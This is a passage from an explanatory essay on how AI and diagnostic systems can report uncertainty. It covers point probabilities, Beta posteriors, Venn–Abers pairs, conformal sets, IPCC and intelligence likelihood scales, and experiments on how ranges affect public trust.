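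Now suppose the system reports 20%, so the doctor leaves patients untreated. With a uniform prior, 1 positive in 8 cases and 199 in 998 both give this credence. With 8 cases, there is a 30% chance that p is above 25%, in which case the hospital should be treating these patients. Learning p exactly would avoid an average of 0.12 units of harm per future patient, or 120 units over 1,000 patients. With 998 cases, the chance that p is above 25% is less than one in 10,000, and more records would prevent almost no harm.

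A perfect laboratory test on the present patient would avoid 0.6 units of harm on average with either record, because the patient has a 20% chance of being sick and missing a sick patient does 3 units of harm. The spread of p therefore helps someone decide whether to collect more records, but not whether to order this test.

Whether to refer a case to a person depends on what that person can see. In the earlier X-ray example, the scans that a model gives 50% may all be toss-ups, or they may be an even mixture of clear positives and clear negatives. With the same harms as before, the model's best policy in either case is to treat everyone, which does 0.5 units of harm per scan. An expert who can read the clear scans would avoid all of this harm for the mixture, but would still have to treat everyone with a toss-up scan, so referring toss-ups would achieve nothing. A rule such as "refer anything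 between 40% and 60%" sends both kinds to the expert.

### The same ten records in different formats

After seven positives in 10, a system could give any of these reports:

| Report | Content | Meaning | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point probability | 0.667 | Credence that the next case is positive | A prior and a model |
| Point with amount of evidence | 0.667, from 10 cases | The same credence, and how many cases it rests on | A way of counting comparable cases |
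| Second-order distribution | Beta(8, 4) | Credence for every range of p | A prior and a model |
| Confidence interval, 95% | 0.348 to 0.933 | The procedure captures p in at least 95% of samples | A model and a sampling plan, but no prior |
| Posterior interval, 95% | 0.390 to 0.891 | Holds 95% of the posterior probability | A prior and a model |
| Venn–Abers pair | 0.636 and 0.727 | One of the two numbers is calibrated | Exchangeable cases |
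| Conformal set, 95% | Positive or negative | Contains the outcome at least 95% of the time | Exchangeable cases |
| Abstention | No answer | Someone else should decide | The costs of errors and of referral |

The second row conveys the most for its length. A reader who knows that the prior was uniform can work out the whole Beta(8, 4) distribution from it, much as Wang's program recovers its counts. That row is harder to produce when the system is a neural network with no count to report.

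Vladimir Vovk and Ivan Petej developed the Venn–Abers method for models that give each case a score. The method labels the new case negative, adds it to past cases with known outcomes, and fits a curve that turns scores into probabilities. The only requirement is that a higher score never gets a lower probability. The method then repeats the fit with the new case labeled positive. Each fit gives a probability for the new case, so the method produces two.

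If the new case has the same score as all 10 past cases, the two answers are 7/11 (if the new case is negative) and 8/11 (if it is positive). The answer that matches the true outcome is the share of positives among all 11 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 11, so its chance of being positive is exactly that share. But nobody knows which of the two answers that is until the outcome is known.

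These are also the ends of Walley's range when s is 1. Someone who needs a single number can divide the higher number by 1 plus the gap between the two. Here that gives 0.667, the same as a uniform prior, and it limits how much worse their logarithmic score can be than the calibrated number's. Like Wang's range, the pair is not an interval for p.

To decide when to abstain, a system needs an estimate of the harm that abstaining does. Suppose that referring a patient does 0.3 units of harm and the specialist is always right. The system should then refer anyone with a probability between 10% and 70%, because treating and not treating would each do more harm on average. This rule uses only the point probability. If the specialist can't resolve some of the cases, the decision also depends on which ones.

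### How to build a conformal set

*Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI* (Caprio, 2025) explains conformal prediction with children's heights. Suppose four similar children are 120, 124, 126 and 130 cm tall, and we want a set of heights that will contain a fifth child's height at least 80% of the time.

1. Pick a candidate height for the fifth child and add it to the list.
2. Work out how unusual each of the five heights is, for example by its distance from the average of the other four.
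3. Find the share of the five that are at least as unusual as the candidate.
4. Keep the candidate if this share is more than 20%.

A candidate height of 136 cm is 11 cm from the average of the other four. The next most unusual height, 120 cm, is 9 cm from the average of the other four. The share of the five heights at least as unusual as the candidate is therefore exactly 20%, counting the candidate, so we reject it. A candidate of 132 cm is only 7 cm from the average of the others, while the 120 cm height is 8 cm from its corresponding average, so we keep the candidate. Testing every possible height this way gives a set from 116.7 to 133.3 cm.

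If the children are exchangeable, each of the five is equally likely to be the most unusual. The method rejects the fifth child's true height only if that child is the most unusual, which happens at most one time in five. This holds without a prior or a correct model. A poor measure of how unusual a height is will make the sets larger, but the guarantee will still hold.

The 80% is an average over all the groups of children that someone might measure, so it doesn't apply separately to each child or kind of child. *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) gives a clinical example in which conformal sets can have the right coverage across all patients without explaining why uncertainty grows for some groups, such as kidney patients. Coverage can also differ between groups. If the sets contain the outcome for 59% of patients in a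 group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 99% of all other patients, overall coverage is still 95%.

A hospital could build separate 95% sets for kidney patients, but it would need records from at least 19 earlier kidney patients, because with fewer the sets can't exclude anything. This is the reference class problem again, because kidney patients also differ in age and sex. If the hospital keeps dividing them into narrower groups, some groups will have too few records.

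A conformal set contains possible outcomes, not possible values of p. In the running example, a natural way to measure how unusual a case is would be to take the share of other cases with a different result. With that measure, the 95% set is "positive or negative" both after 10 records and after 1,000, because no amount of data makes a 30% chance of a negative result negligible. For numerical predictions, Caprio warns that a set twice as wide doesn't mean twice as much uncertainty.

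### A precise number or a range

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues against rounding an uncertain estimate because this discards information. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 should report 0.37, rather than "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely", and add how far they expect it to move, for instance by a factor of two after another hour's thought. They could also give a standard error.

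Rounding can matter when someone uses the estimate in a further calculation. Rounding 12% to 10% before multiplying it by other figures makes the result too low by a sixth. Statements about resilience also have to fit the rules of probability. If an hour's thought would either double or halve an estimate of 0.37, the chance of doubling must be one third, since otherwise the person should already have a different estimate.

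A diagnostic system can calculate how resilient its probability estimate is to new evidence. After seven positives in 10 cases, it could report 0.667 and add that 10 more cases would typically move this estimate by about nine percentage points. After 700 positives in 1,000, 10 more cases would typically move the estimate by only about 0.1 points. An evaluator can compare these predicted changes with the actual changes when more cases arrive.

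One reason to report a range is that it is short and familiar to most people. A single figure such as 12% may make the speaker sound like an expert, and a busy reader can copy it into a spreadsheet without the caveat. Some people also find that no single number seems better justified than its neighbours, which is close to Levi's reason for using credal sets.

A range such as "30% to 50%" could be a credal set, an interval for p, or a guess about the probability the speaker would settle on after more thought. If the treatment threshold is 40%, a doctor also can't decide from the range alone whether to treat. A machine should usually give both the precise number and a labelled range, since this adds only a few words.

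### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, reports uncertainty on two scales, confidence and likelihood. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define confidence as a judgement in words, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. They say that confidence should not be interpreted as a probability. Likelihood is a probability, expressed in numbers or in terms with defined ranges.

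Authors should give an event's likelihood only if they have high or very high confidence in the estimate, and they then don't need to state that confidence. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. These rules distinguish a well-supported 50% from a lack of evidence, which a point probability alone can't do. When there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution or a numerical range to any of the likelihood terms.

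American intelligence agencies adopted a similar separation after their flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how analysts express uncertainty. ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies, set out the current rules in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015). Under these rules, likelihood refers to an event and confidence to the basis for the judgement, and an analyst may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

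The two institutions define the same words differently:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a probability of 40% "unlikely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". A system that uses such words should print the numbers beside them.

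Confidence in this sense differs from resilience. The player knows exactly how the green boxes work, so the 45% deserves high confidence, yet one coin will move it to 90% or about 8%. The player couldn't learn from a "high confidence" label that the box is worth testing. ODNI partly addresses this by asking analysts, where appropriate, to name developments that would change their uncertainty.

Even specialists find it difficult to report uncertainty on two scales. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports criticism that IPCC authors applied the framework of confidence and likelihood scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

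### How readers take a range

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed in Britain, 1,484,000. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others were told instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

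Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They used an estimate that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, with a range from 10% to 34%. The table gives the change in average trust on a seven-point scale, compared with people who saw only the 17% figure.

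| Added to the figure | Trust in the number, 2020 experiment | Trust in its source, 2020 experiment | Trust in the number, 12 countries | Trust in its source, 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.21 | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| A statement in words | −1.01 | −0.36 | −0.26 | −0.12 |

The −0.21, +0.03 and −0.06 could easily be due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found that giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while stating the uncertainty in words lowered it by 0.55. They also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made readers see it as slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

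Ranges therefore seem to do little harm, but readers may not learn much from them either. In the second online experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Kerr and colleagues also studied 2,309 people in Britain, some of whom saw a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day. Those who saw it with a range of 371 to 1,081 rated the forecast as no more uncertain than those who saw no range did.

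Some earlier studies found stronger and more mixed reactions to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These experiments measured trust in published statistics, not the quality of decisions, and none of the figures came from an AI system. They are good evidence that a system can show a range without losing readers' trust, but they give little reason to think that a doctor who sees "0.39 to 0.89" will act differently from one who sees "0.66 to 0.68". If the width of the range matters to a decision, the system should explain how, for example that more records could reverse the choice of treatment.

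### Naming the guarantee and asking questions

Trivedi and Nord call it "construct drift" when researchers calculate uncertainty about one thing and use it to support a claim about another. Their examples include treating disagreement among neural networks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty without checking it against outcomes. They want every report of uncertainty to include what is being estimated, the decision it should serve, the kind of uncertainty reported, and the justification for it.

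A diagnostic system could meet this demand in two sentences: "The rate of positives among patients like this one has a 95% probability of lying between 0.39 and 0.89. This assumes that all rates were equally plausible beforehand and that the 10 recorded patients are typical." The label "95% interval" alone wouldn't be enough, because many researchers in the surveys described earlier misread confidence intervals. Someone still has to test the coverage or calibration, since a stated guarantee may be false.

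Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that numbers are not enough for a system that holds a conversation. Users often leave out information that the answer depends on, and more training data can't supply it. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for example, depends on the country, and one study found ambiguities of this kind in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches. When information is missing, the system should ask for it. If it is still unsure, it should explain which answers remain possible, why it can't choose between them, and what would settle the question.

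This is difficult. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a test in which the best model, the now outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo, recognised ambiguous questions 57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A system that asks too many questions will lose users. An explanation may also repeat the usual list of possibilities from the training data instead of those the system is weighing. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that numbers are better when the recipient is another program, which can easily compare a probability with a threshold for abstaining.

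The verbal statement in the trust experiments was a vague sentence that gave no reasons, so its poor results don't count against such explanations. An explanation can also contain numbers. Suppose a system reports that a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, and adds that the chance would be 40% if the patient had recently been abroad and 10% if not. These figures are consistent with the 20% if a third of such patients have been abroad. A doctor who doesn't ask about travel leaves everyone untreated, which does an average of 0.6 units of harm. A doctor who asks can treat only the travellers, which reduces the average to 0.4.
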